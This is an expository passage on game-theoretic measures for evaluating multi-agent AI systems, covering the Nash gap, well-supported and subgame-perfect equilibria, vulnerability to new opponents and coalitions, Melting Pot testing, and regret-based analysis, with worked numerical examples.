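Suppose a purchasing agent earns 10 from a correct order and 5 from a wrong one. If it places the wrong order 1% of the time, it earns 9.95 on average and its deviation gain is 0.05. Very different behaviour can produce the same gain:

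| Behaviour | Probability of the worse action | Cost of that action | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slightly wrong | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Often slightly wrong | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rarely very wrong | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

If the agent's owner cares only about total earnings, the average is the right measure, and all three agents lose 50 on average over 1,000 orders. But a wrong order may also halt another company's production line. The purchasing agent's payoff doesn't include that harm, and only one of the three agents may cause it.

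A stricter condition limits the cost of every action that a player uses. In *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, 2007), a profile is an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium if every pure strategy played with positive probability earns within ε of a best response. The smallest ε that satisfies this condition is

$$\max_i \; \max_{t:\,\sigma_i(t)>0} \ell_i(t).$$

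For the three purchasing agents, the largest payoff loss from any action they sometimes play, compared with their best action, is 0.05, 0.10 and 5. In the Chicken example where both drivers swerve with probability 0.6, this loss is 0.20. The Nash gap is only 0.12 because it weights the loss by the 60% chance that a driver chooses the worse action.

*Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported version and "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" for the weaker one. These terms are easy to confuse, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing values of ε from different papers.

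The well-supported measure gives an action played once in a billion games the same weight as one played half the time. Neural networks usually give every legal action some probability, so the result may depend entirely on an action that the agent will almost certainly never choose. One solution is to ignore actions below a stated probability, such as 0.1%, and report the largest loss in payoff among the rest.

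An evaluator who can only sample the agent's choices may never see a rare action. It takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that has a 1% probability, and 2,995 samples if the probability is 0.1%. Foster's experiment with language models collected 40 replies to each version of a prompt, which gives only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a 1% action.

The ordinary gap does limit how often a player makes large errors. If a player's deviation gain is δ, it chooses actions that give up more than c in payoff with probability at most δ/c. With a gain of 0.05, for example, actions that give up more than 1 occur at most 5% of the time.

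This limit also helps explain how to convert an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one. The conversion takes probability away from actions whose expected payoff is more than c below the best action's and gives it to better ones. If the original gap is δ, this moves at most δ/c of each player's probability. It also changes the payoffs of the other players' actions, so both c and δ/c have to be small compared with ε, the tolerance of the well-supported equilibrium. The original gap must therefore be of order ε².

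Daskalakis and colleagues cite a lemma by Chen, Deng and Teng for two-player games with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The lemma converts an ε²/(8n)-approximate equilibrium into an ε-well-supported one in polynomial time. With ten strategies and ε = 0.1, the approximate equilibrium's gap must be at most 0.000125. Liu uses a version for n players with k actions each, which requires a gap of at most ε²/(16kn). With ten players, ten actions each and the same ε, the gap must be at most 0.00000625.

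The conversion can help a developer who is free to change the agents. An evaluator can't use it to show that the original agents avoid actions that lower their payoffs, because the conversion produces a different strategy profile.

### Mistakes after a move that nobody makes

The well-supported measure does not help when an agent always makes the same mistake in a rare situation. Suppose the purchasing agent places the wrong order only after an unusual message that its supplier sends 1% of the time. The agent is playing a single pure strategy that gives up 0.05 on average, so both measures are 0.05. If the supplier never sends the message, both are zero.

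The following game has such a mistake. Player 2 can either stay, which ends the game, or probe. If player 2 probes, player 1 chooses a good or a bad response.

| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 stays | 5 | 3 |
| Player 2 probes, player 1 responds well | 4 | 2 |
| Player 2 probes, player 1 responds badly | −5 | 2 |

Suppose player 2 stays, and player 1 would respond badly if player 2 probed. Player 2 earns 3 and would earn only 2 by probing. Player 1 can't gain by changing its response, because it never has to respond. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the gap is zero. But by probing, player 2 can lower player 1's payoff by ten units while giving up one itself. If player 1 would respond well, the same probe would lower player 1's payoff by only one unit.

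In a zero-sum version of the game, player 2's payoffs are the negatives of player 1's: −5 for staying, −4 for probing if player 1 responds well, and 5 if it responds badly. Player 2 now has a reason to look for the mistake:

| Player 1's planned response | Gap in the mixed-motive game | Gap in the zero-sum game | Player 1's loss if player 2 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0 | 10 | 10 |

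Some off-path mistakes remain invisible in two-player zero-sum games too. For example, if player 1 earns 5 when player 2 stays, and its mistake reduces what it earns after a probe from 8 to 6, player 2 still has no reason to probe. Such a mistake can't bring player 1 below the 5 it already earns, so the worst-case guarantee still holds, but mixed-motive games don't provide this protection.

An off-path mistake does affect the gap if some player can benefit by steering play to it. In the earlier example of two farmers, the learner's failure to put up a fence made the gap large because an intruder would have profited. In the game of staying and probing, player 1 has a similar weakness, but player 2 would gain nothing by exploiting it.

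Training may leave this kind of mistake in place. If player 2 probes with probability p during training, switching from the bad response to the good one raises player 1's expected payoff by 9p. As player 2 learns not to probe, player 1's incentive to improve shrinks to zero. If player 2 learns quickly, player 1 may still have the bad response when training ends. Player 2 could later probe by accident, or an agent with some other reason to probe could take its place.

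### Agents that unite against a deviator

Responses to moves that nobody makes can also keep the gap small by deterring those moves. In their work on Diplomacy, Anthony and colleagues warn that an agent could have low exploitability without being good at the game if all its copies followed a fixed list of moves and united to defeat anyone who departed from it.

Suppose seven copies of an agent follow such a list of moves and score 1/7, or about 14.3%, on average. If one departs from the list, the other six attack it and it scores almost nothing. No deviation raises a player's score, so the gap is zero even with an exact best response. But a single copy among six unrelated agents would have no allies, and its list of moves might be useless.

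Anthony and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not report that their agents behave this way, and their other tests suggest that the agents do not depend on it. The FPPI-2 agent had one of the lowest exploitability scores in the few-shot test. A single FPPI-2 agent also played against six copies of an agent trained by each of five other methods. It averaged between 19.4% and 32.5% against four of them, and 13.8%, slightly below an equal share, against the fifth, IBR. An agent that needed its copies to follow the same list of moves would probably have done much worse in these games.

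The threat of punishing deviators can sustain a good arrangement as well as a poor one. Anthony and colleagues note that conditional cooperators such as tit-for-tat can resist invasion by other strategies better than players who always cooperate. The gap measures only the gain from deviating alone, and two deviators who help each other might defeat the threat.

### Measuring the gap from every state

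One way to find off-path mistakes is to calculate the gap from every state, including those that never arise. For a state s, the deviation gain is

$$\delta_i(\sigma \mid s) = \max_t u_i(t, \sigma_{-i} \mid s) - u_i(\sigma \mid s),$$

where both payoffs count only what happens from s onwards. The evaluator can then report the largest gain over all players and states. In the game of staying and probing, player 1's gain after a probe is 4 − (−5) = 9, so this measure is 9 instead of zero.

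If the players can see everything that has happened, a gap of zero from every state means that the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this stricter version of Nash equilibrium, which requires the players to be in equilibrium after every possible history. Measuring the gap from every state would also expose a threat to unite against a deviator if some of the players preferred not to carry it out.

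Tit-for-tat illustrates what the measure adds. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players have no deviation gain at the start. After an accidental defection, their strategies are no longer best responses:

| Previous round | Player | Payoff from tit-for-tat | Best-response payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Either | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| One defected | The one who defected | 23.7 | 27 | 3.3 |
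| One defected | The one who cooperated | 26.3 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Both defected | Either | 10 | 27 | 17 |

After one defection, the players take turns retaliating forever. If both defect in the same round, they never cooperate again, although either could restore cooperation by cooperating in the next two rounds.

Agents can have a gap of zero from every state and still recover poorly from accidents. With the same discount factor, two grim-trigger players have no deviation gain in any state. Once anyone has defected, both keep defecting, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But a single accident reduces each player's future payoff from 30 to 10, which is less than tit-for-tat players earn after the same accident. An evaluator who cares about recovery therefore also has to measure payoffs after accidents.

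In the 100-round example, each player can gain 2 in the one round that remains after 99 rounds of cooperation, so the gain per remaining round rises from 0.02 at the start to 2 at the end. Grim trigger would therefore fail a limit of 0.05 per remaining round if the limit applied throughout the game, but would pass if it applied only at the start.

In a small Markov game, measuring from every state takes little extra work. The earlier method for finding a best response already calculates its value in each state, so the evaluator only has to calculate the profile's own value there. In a large game, the evaluator has to train exploiters from a sample of starting states. The largest gain they find is a lower bound, because the worst mistake may be in a state outside the sample. Many simulators also can't start from an arbitrary state.

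A large gain may come from a state that no plausible opponent would create. Averaging over states reduces the influence of such cases, but it can hide rare mistakes, just as the original gap can. Reporting the largest gains with the states where they occur lets readers judge which gains are important.

Hidden information causes another difficulty. Suppose player 2 has two kinds of probe, A and B, which player 1 can't tell apart, and the good response to either one is bad against the other. If player 2 never probes, Bayes' rule gives no probabilities for A and B after a probe. Whether player 1's response is right depends on what it believes, so the evaluator has to choose a belief before measuring the gain.

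### Letting players make accidental moves

Trembling-hand perfection, another idea of Selten's, provides such beliefs by assuming that players sometimes choose actions by accident. Consider versions of the game in which every player must choose each action with at least some small probability whenever it moves. A profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if equilibria of these versions come arbitrarily close to it as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the original game with one kind of probe, the profile with the bad response fails this test because player 1 does better by responding well, however rarely player 2 probes by accident.

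An evaluator can use the same idea by adding accidental moves and measuring the gap in the modified game. If player 2 probes by accident 1% of the time, player 1's bad response lowers its average payoff by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Dividing this by the probability of a probe gives the full loss of 9.

This works less well for mistakes that take several accidents to reach. If player 1 has to respond only after three independent accidents, each with a probability of 1%, its mistake adds 0.000009 to the gap. An exploiter would encounter the situation only once in a million games on average. Making accidents more common would help the exploiter find the mistake, but it would also change the game, and the best strategy against a clumsy opponent may not be best against a careful one.

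The evaluator also has to assume which accidents are more likely. With the two hidden kinds of probe, the right response depends on whether A or B happens more often by accident. Reporting results under several such assumptions would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

Both approaches detect mistakes, so they miss harm a player can't prevent. Suppose player 1 had no choice after a probe and always received −5. The gap would be zero from every state, and accidental moves would reveal no better response for player 1. Player 2 could still lower player 1's payoff by ten units by giving up one unit of its own.

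## New opponents and coalitions

The Nash gap measures how much one player could gain by changing its strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. An agent that meets unfamiliar partners after training faces a different problem, because the other players' strategies change while its own stays fixed.

### How much a player can lose

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a player's vulnerability as the furthest its payoff can fall when the others change their strategies. If $S'_{-i}$ is the set of strategies the others might use, then

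$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma, S'_{-i}) = u_i(\sigma) - \min_{s' \in S'_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, s').$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, this equals the opponent's deviation gain if the opponent may use any strategy. In Chicken, the two can be far apart:

| Profile | Row's payoff | Row's worst-case payoff | Row's vulnerability | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row drives on, Column swerves | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
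| Row swerves, Column drives on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each swerves half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three profiles are equilibria, so their gap is zero, but Row's vulnerability ranges from 0 to 4. Low vulnerability isn't always good. Two drivers who always crash have zero vulnerability because their payoffs can't fall any further, so an evaluator should also report the worst-case payoff.

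The opponent's own loss also varies. In the first profile, Column has to give up its own payoff of 1 to lower Row's by 4. In the mixed equilibrium, Column earns 2 whatever it does, so it can lower Row's payoff by 1.5 without losing anything. It might do so without any wish to hurt Row.

As with best responses, the evaluator only needs to search pure strategies. With two players, the evaluator can train an exploiter to lower the victim's payoff, and the resulting drop is a lower bound on the victim's vulnerability. With more players, the search covers combinations of the opponents' strategies, and nine opponents with ten actions each have a billion combinations.

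### Agents trained for different equilibria

Agents can also fail together when nobody intends harm. MacQueen and Wright use a game like the earlier matching game, but with payoffs of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If Row and Column learned different equilibria with their original partners, they earn nothing together. Either could gain 1 by switching, so NashConv for the new pair is 2. An evaluator can therefore detect the problem with the gap, but only by measuring it for the new pair.

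Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players end up in. It is harder when the players prefer different equilibria. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses the example of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple choose between opera and football. Both get 0 if they go to different events. If they go to the same one, whoever prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each picks their favourite with probability 3/5, so they meet only 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than either would get at the other's favourite event.

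A rule for selecting equilibria can help if all players use it. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) compares equilibria by payoff and risk. In one version of the Stag Hunt, hunting stag gives each player 4 if both do it and gives 0 to a player who does it alone, while hunting hare always gives 3. Both players would rather hunt stag together, but hunting stag is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other will do so with probability at least 3/4. A player's vulnerability is 4 in the stag equilibrium and 0 in the hare equilibrium.

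Agents trained separately may not learn the same rules. MacQueen and Wright trained agents 30 times on a tiny three-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands was dealt at random and sends one of two signals. The other two must each choose the action that matches the hand. Everyone earns 1 if both choose correctly and 0 otherwise. Agents from different runs learned opposite meanings for the signals. Mixing players from different runs produced a vulnerability of about 1, the entire payoff.

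The problem also occurs in much larger games. DORA, the agent Bakhtin and colleagues trained for Diplomacy in 2021, plays well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents, according to MacQueen and Wright.

### Two players against a third

Several players may also change their strategies together. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with the three-player game Offense-Defense. Player 0 relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or one another.

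An attack on player 0 takes β from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. A player who attacks player 0 also leaves itself exposed, and loses β if the other attacker targets it. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out. When player 0 relaxes, the payoffs are:

| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
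| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack player 0 | −2β | β | β |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium, so its gap is zero. If player 1 alone turns on player 0, it takes β from player 0 but loses β to player 2. Likewise, player 2 would lose to player 1 whatever it took from player 0, and player 0 gains nothing by defending when nobody is attacking it. But if players 1 and 2 both turn on player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β, which is its vulnerability.

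Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, introduced a stricter condition. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together in a way that benefits every member, assuming everyone outside the group stays the same. An evaluator can extend the deviation gain to a coalition C by finding the joint deviation that most helps whichever member gains least:

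$$\delta_C(\sigma) = \max_{t_C} \min_{i \in C} \big[ u_i(t_C, \sigma_{-C}) - u_i(\sigma) \big].$$

For a coalition of one, this is the ordinary deviation gain. For players 1 and 2 in the first row, it is β. If player 0 defends instead, everyone still earns 0 and the profile is still an equilibrium with the same gap. But the two attackers can no longer both gain, and this profile is a strong Nash equilibrium.

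Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain 2 by switching to cooperation together. Each would then want to defect again. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore counts only self-enforcing agreements to deviate, which no smaller group within the coalition can profitably break by a self-enforcing agreement of its own. Mutual defection is coalition-proof by this standard.

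The Offense-Defense equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes is not coalition-proof. If both attackers agree to target player 0, each earns β. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because attacking the other would also earn it β.

A coalition can gain with or without harming other players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain by switching together from defection to cooperation, but two sellers who agree to raise prices gain at the buyers' expense. An evaluator therefore also needs to record what happens to players outside the coalition.

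Checking every coalition quickly becomes expensive. With n players, there are $2^n - 1$ possible coalitions, and k members with m actions each have $m^k$ joint actions. Adding these up over all coalitions gives $(m+1)^n - 1$:

| Players, with 10 actions each | Coalitions | Individual actions to check | Joint actions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 30 | 1,330 |
| 7 | 127 | 70 | about 19.5 million |
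| 20 | about 1 million | 200 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

A coalition may need to randomize over joint actions, because every member has to gain. Suppose two members each have a payoff of 1 and can switch to payoffs of (3, 0) or (0, 3). Neither switch benefits both, but choosing between them with a shared coin toss gives each member an average of 1.5. A linear program can find the best way to randomize together, although its size grows with the number of joint actions. If the members have to randomize independently, the problem is no longer linear.

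In Diplomacy, the evaluator would need a team of exploiters for each of the 120 coalitions with two or more members. Testing only pairs reduces this to 21 teams. It may make sense to start with agents that could easily coordinate, such as those from the same developer.

### When new opponents can do little harm

MacQueen and Wright also identify games in which self-play does protect agents from new opponents. They start with polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up its payoffs. Offense-Defense has this structure, and its pairwise games are all zero-sum.

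When a pairwise game is constant-sum, an opponent can lower a player's payoff only by as much as it gains. If every pair is within γ of equilibrium in its own game, each opponent can lower the player's payoff by at most γ, and n − 1 opponents together can lower it by at most (n − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 could each gain β in their separate games with player 0, so γ = β and the bound is 2β, which equals player 0's vulnerability.

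Most games don't split up this neatly. MacQueen and Wright therefore look for a constant-sum polymatrix game whose payoffs all lie within δ of the real ones, and prove that

$$\text{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

The extra 2δ allows for one error in the player's current payoff and another in its worst-case payoff. The theorem covers strategies taken from a coarse correlated equilibrium, which many self-play methods converge to. It requires γ to hold for every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the approximating game.

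The bound is less useful when interests overlap a lot. In Chicken, total payoffs range from 0 to 6, so the closest constant-sum game has a total of 3 and differs from Chicken by 1.5 in some individual payoffs. One such game has γ = 1, which gives a bound of 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. That equals the vulnerability of a driver who always drives on, but it is also the full range of payoffs, so no strategy's vulnerability could exceed it anyway.

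A second version of the theorem considers only opponents who also learned through self-play, so the approximation has to be accurate only for strategies that self-play can produce. In one of the paper's examples, a card game splits into pairwise games only when players can't fold good cards, which is a dominated choice.

MacQueen and Wright tested this version on three-player Leduc hold'em. They ran CFR+, a faster form of counterfactual regret minimization, 900 times from random starting points. They divided the resulting strategy profiles into 30 groups of 30 and fitted a polymatrix game to each group. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026.

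They compared these bounds with the largest fall in payoff when players from different profiles in the same group met. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the actual fall, and 2.51 times on average, so the fall was typically around 0.01. The profiles also had Nash gaps of at most 0.013, a tenth of the 0.130 that earlier researchers had reported for this game.

These opponents all came from the same algorithm, and none was searching for a weakness. They also played fairly similarly, since the most different profiles in each group were only 0.21 to 0.26 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, in how often they reached each outcome. The results are weak evidence about opponents trained another way. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em has a similar structure, which would help explain why self-play works so well there, but the game is too large to check directly.

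In the tiny Hanabi game, δ was 0.5 and γ was about zero, so the bound was 1 and matched the vulnerability. The paper's main text describes both δ and γ as much higher than in Leduc, but its appendix shows that only δ was.

### The case for the gap

Worst-case vulnerability can be too pessimistic, because it includes opponents who would harm themselves to hurt the agent. Few drivers would deliberately crash just to hurt another driver. An agent built to withstand such opponents in Chicken would always swerve, giving up any chance of earning 4.

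Leaving out implausible opponents makes the measure more realistic, but the evaluator then has to guess whom the agent will meet. The Nash gap doesn't depend on such a guess, so two evaluators who calculate it exactly for the same profile and payoffs will get the same answer.

One compromise is to limit how much of its own payoff the opponent may give up. In the equilibrium where Row drives on, a Column player willing to give up 0.1 can drive on 10% of the time, which lowers Row's payoff by 0.4. In the mixed equilibrium, Column can lower Row's payoff by the full 1.5 even with a limit of zero. Reporting vulnerability at several limits would show which losses require a spiteful opponent.

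Equilibrium strategies can also do well against unfamiliar opponents, even when no guarantee applies. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, which has infinitely many equilibria. They chose an equilibrium strategy with the best worst-case payoff against opponents who also follow equilibria from a known family. It played against ten agents from a class project, which used neural networks, opponent modelling and other methods. The equilibrium agent finished first with a total payoff of about 281,000, and the runner-up earned 254,000. A second equilibrium strategy did equally well. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small game and a small group of student projects.

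### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Another option is to test the agent with partners it never trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a test suite for this. Developers can train in each game as much as they like, but not with the test's partner agents. The tested agents can be visitors or residents, as in the Concordia contest that Smith and colleagues describe, but in Melting Pot their score is their own average reward.

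Some agents that did well in training failed these tests. Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" agents to maximize the group's average reward. In Stag Hunt and a version of the Battle of the Sexes, two kinds of prosocial agent scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but with new partners their scores were closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the simple Stag Hunt above, the gap would also fail to reveal this weakness, because no player gains by giving up the stag hunt while their partner continues it.

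Prosocial training wasn't always worse. In Clean Up, where players have to clean a shared river for berries to grow, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

The suite also trains exploiters against each set of test partners to estimate how well an agent could do. If only one agent is tested, the exploiter's lead over it is a lower bound on what that agent could gain by changing its strategy. This lead shows how well the agent adapts to its partners. The exploiters described earlier instead test how well a frozen agent withstands an opponent.

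*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Agents scored close to random in several groups of games, including Collaborative Cooking. In one cooking scenario, a random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent partners, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Melting Pot usually scores random play as 0 and the exploiter as 1, but in some scenarios the exploiter was no better than random. In Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. The training method that came last in the 2021 version came first in the 2022 version, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mainly to a component that rescales rewards during learning. A higher score may therefore reflect better training in general rather than better social skills.

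More recent work builds on the suite. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six of its games, including Chicken and Stag Hunt, to train agents alongside teammates with fixed policies. *Beyond the high score* (2025) looks at profiles of agents' prosocial abilities instead of a single score.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measure performance and exploitability side by side in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each match has 1,000 rounds, and the opponents are 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s. An agent's population return is its average score against them. Its within-population exploitability is the most that any of them wins against it. Some of the results were:

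| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| PopRL, trained against the population and a copy of itself | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

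Random play is the equilibrium strategy and has a true exploitability of zero. Its measured value of 9.31 comes partly from taking the maximum of noisy results. On average, random play doesn't lose to any opponent, but it doesn't beat weak ones either. Greenberg does far better against this population while losing very little to opponents that can exploit it.

But testing against a fixed population can miss weaknesses. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new exploiters against each of the 43 programs, the exploiters won 420.3 on average, compared with 316.1 for the best opponent already in the population.

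Strong results against familiar opponents may also not carry over to new ones. A learning agent reached a return of about 220 when trained on the whole population of programs, but averaged 120 to 130 when trained on 33 of them and tested on the other ten.

Lanctot and colleagues studied rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, but they suggest that testing against a population of opponents may be the only satisfying way to judge agents in general-sum or many-player games, where an optimal strategy has no clear definition. Each game would need its own suitable population, and the test would reveal only the weaknesses that at least one member can exploit.

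## Agents that keep learning during play

Every gap described so far compares fixed strategies. If the agents keep adapting to one another, a measured gap may soon be out of date. An evaluator can instead examine the record of what the agents did, or their learning rules.

### Regret and the record of play

Regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned under some fixed change to its own choices, keeping everyone else's past actions as they were. External regret considers only switching to a single action for the whole game. If the players chose the joint action $a^t$ in round t, player i's average external regret over T rounds is

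$$R_i = \max_b \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \big].$$

The order of the rounds makes no difference to this average. Let μ(a) be the share of rounds in which the players chose the joint action a. Then

$$R_i = \max_b \sum_a \mu(a) \big[ u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) \big].$$

Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from μ and tells each player its part. The right-hand side is what player i would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to b in advance. If no player can gain more than ε this way, μ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. So when every player's average external regret is at most ε, the record of play is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, in any game with any number of players.

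Many learning rules are "no-regret", meaning their average regret shrinks to zero whatever the other players do. Zhang and Sandholm note that with counterfactual regret minimization, total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T. The bound on average regret therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

A correlated equilibrium has to withstand more deviations. A player may hear its part first and then apply a rule φ that replaces each action with another, such as "drive on whenever told to swerve". The two gaps are

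$$\text{coarse gap} = \max_{i,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big], \qquad \text{correlated gap} = \max_{i,\,\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

The correlated gap is the largest average swap regret of any player. It is never smaller than the coarse gap, because φ may replace every action with the same one. If the players randomize independently, a player's own action gives no information about the other players' actions, so both gaps equal the Nash gap.

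Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly. Both swerved in a third of the rounds, only Row swerved in another third, and only Column swerved in the rest. Each earned (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3 on average. Column swerved two thirds of the time, so Row would also have averaged 8/3 by always driving on, and less by always swerving. The same is true of Column, so the coarse gap is zero.

The correlated gap is zero too. In the rounds when Row swerved, Column swerved half the time, so swerving and driving on were equally good for Row. In the rounds when Row drove on, Column always swerved, so driving on was better.

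### Separating the strategies

An evaluator who extracts each driver's strategy from this record finds that each swerves with probability 2/3. If the drivers play these strategies independently, they crash in one round out of nine, although they never crashed in the record. Each earns 22/9 and could earn 24/9 by always driving on, so the Nash gap is 2/9, or about 0.22.

With two players, the deviation gain of the separated strategies $\bar\sigma$ has two parts:

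$$\delta_i(\bar\sigma) = R_i + \big[u_i(\mu) - u_i(\bar\sigma)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what the player loses when the correlation disappears. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' bracketed terms cancel, so NashConv equals the sum of the two regrets. This is why no-regret learning can produce near-equilibrium poker strategies. According to MacQueen and Wright, a similar result holds in constant-sum polymatrix games, where the strategies extracted from an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium form an nε-Nash equilibrium.

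In mixed-motive games, low regret during training is evidence about how well the agents did together, when their shared history coordinated them. It generally doesn't bound the Nash gap of the strategies they learned or their vulnerability to new opponents.

### Bad actions with negative regret

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, give a version with four actions per player, which works like a choice of radio channel. Two agents each pick channel 1 or 2 and an ordinary or wasteful setting. Both earn 1 if their channels match and 0 if they don't, but the wasteful setting reduces its user's payoff by 1/3. The wasteful actions are strictly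 dominated, because switching to the ordinary setting on the same channel always raises an agent's payoff by 1/3.

Suppose the agents always use the wasteful settings but always match, spending half the rounds on each channel. Each earns 2/3. If one agent had instead stuck to the ordinary setting of one channel, it would have matched only half the time and earned 1/2. Every fixed action would have earned less than 2/3, so the agent's regret is negative.

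| Measure | Value in this record |
|---|---|
| Coarse gap | −1/6 |
| Correlated gap | 1/3 |
| Nash gap of the separated strategies | 1/3 |

The correlated gap reveals the waste because φ can replace each wasteful setting with the ordinary setting of the same channel. Switching to a single fixed action would also give up the coordination.

Common learning rules may never produce such a record. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules eliminates strictly dominated actions in two-player games. This class includes regret matching, in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having played it. Boone and Mertikopoulos study rules that favour actions with high past payoffs while keeping some randomness. Under these rules, a pure strategy profile is stable and attracts nearby play only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, where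 any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Knowing the learning rule can therefore rule out behaviour that a small coarse gap permits.

Regret can also be large when no player could gain by deviating. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players cooperate every round and earn 3 each. Constant defection would have earned 5 per round against the same cooperative moves, so each player has an average regret of 2. But the other player would have retaliated against defection, and with γ = 0.9 neither can gain by deviating. Regret does not account for how opponents would respond to a change in play, and an opponent can exploit a learner that ignores these responses.

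### Steering a learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a repeated game between a learner and an "optimizer" that knows how the learner learns. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn in one round by announcing a strategy, possibly mixed, if the learner then best responds and breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating a suitable fixed strategy.

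The optimizer can do better against a "mean-based" learner, which nearly always plays one of the actions that would have earned the most so far. Many common no-regret rules are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its past payoffs. To prove that the optimizer can do better, Deng and colleagues use the following game, in which one of the learner's payoffs is set to 0.1 here. The optimizer picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

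| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it announces Bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If the probability is one half or less, the optimizer's average payoff is at most zero whichever column the learner picks. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

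Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. If the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, with ties again going the optimizer's way, play goes as follows:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
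| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

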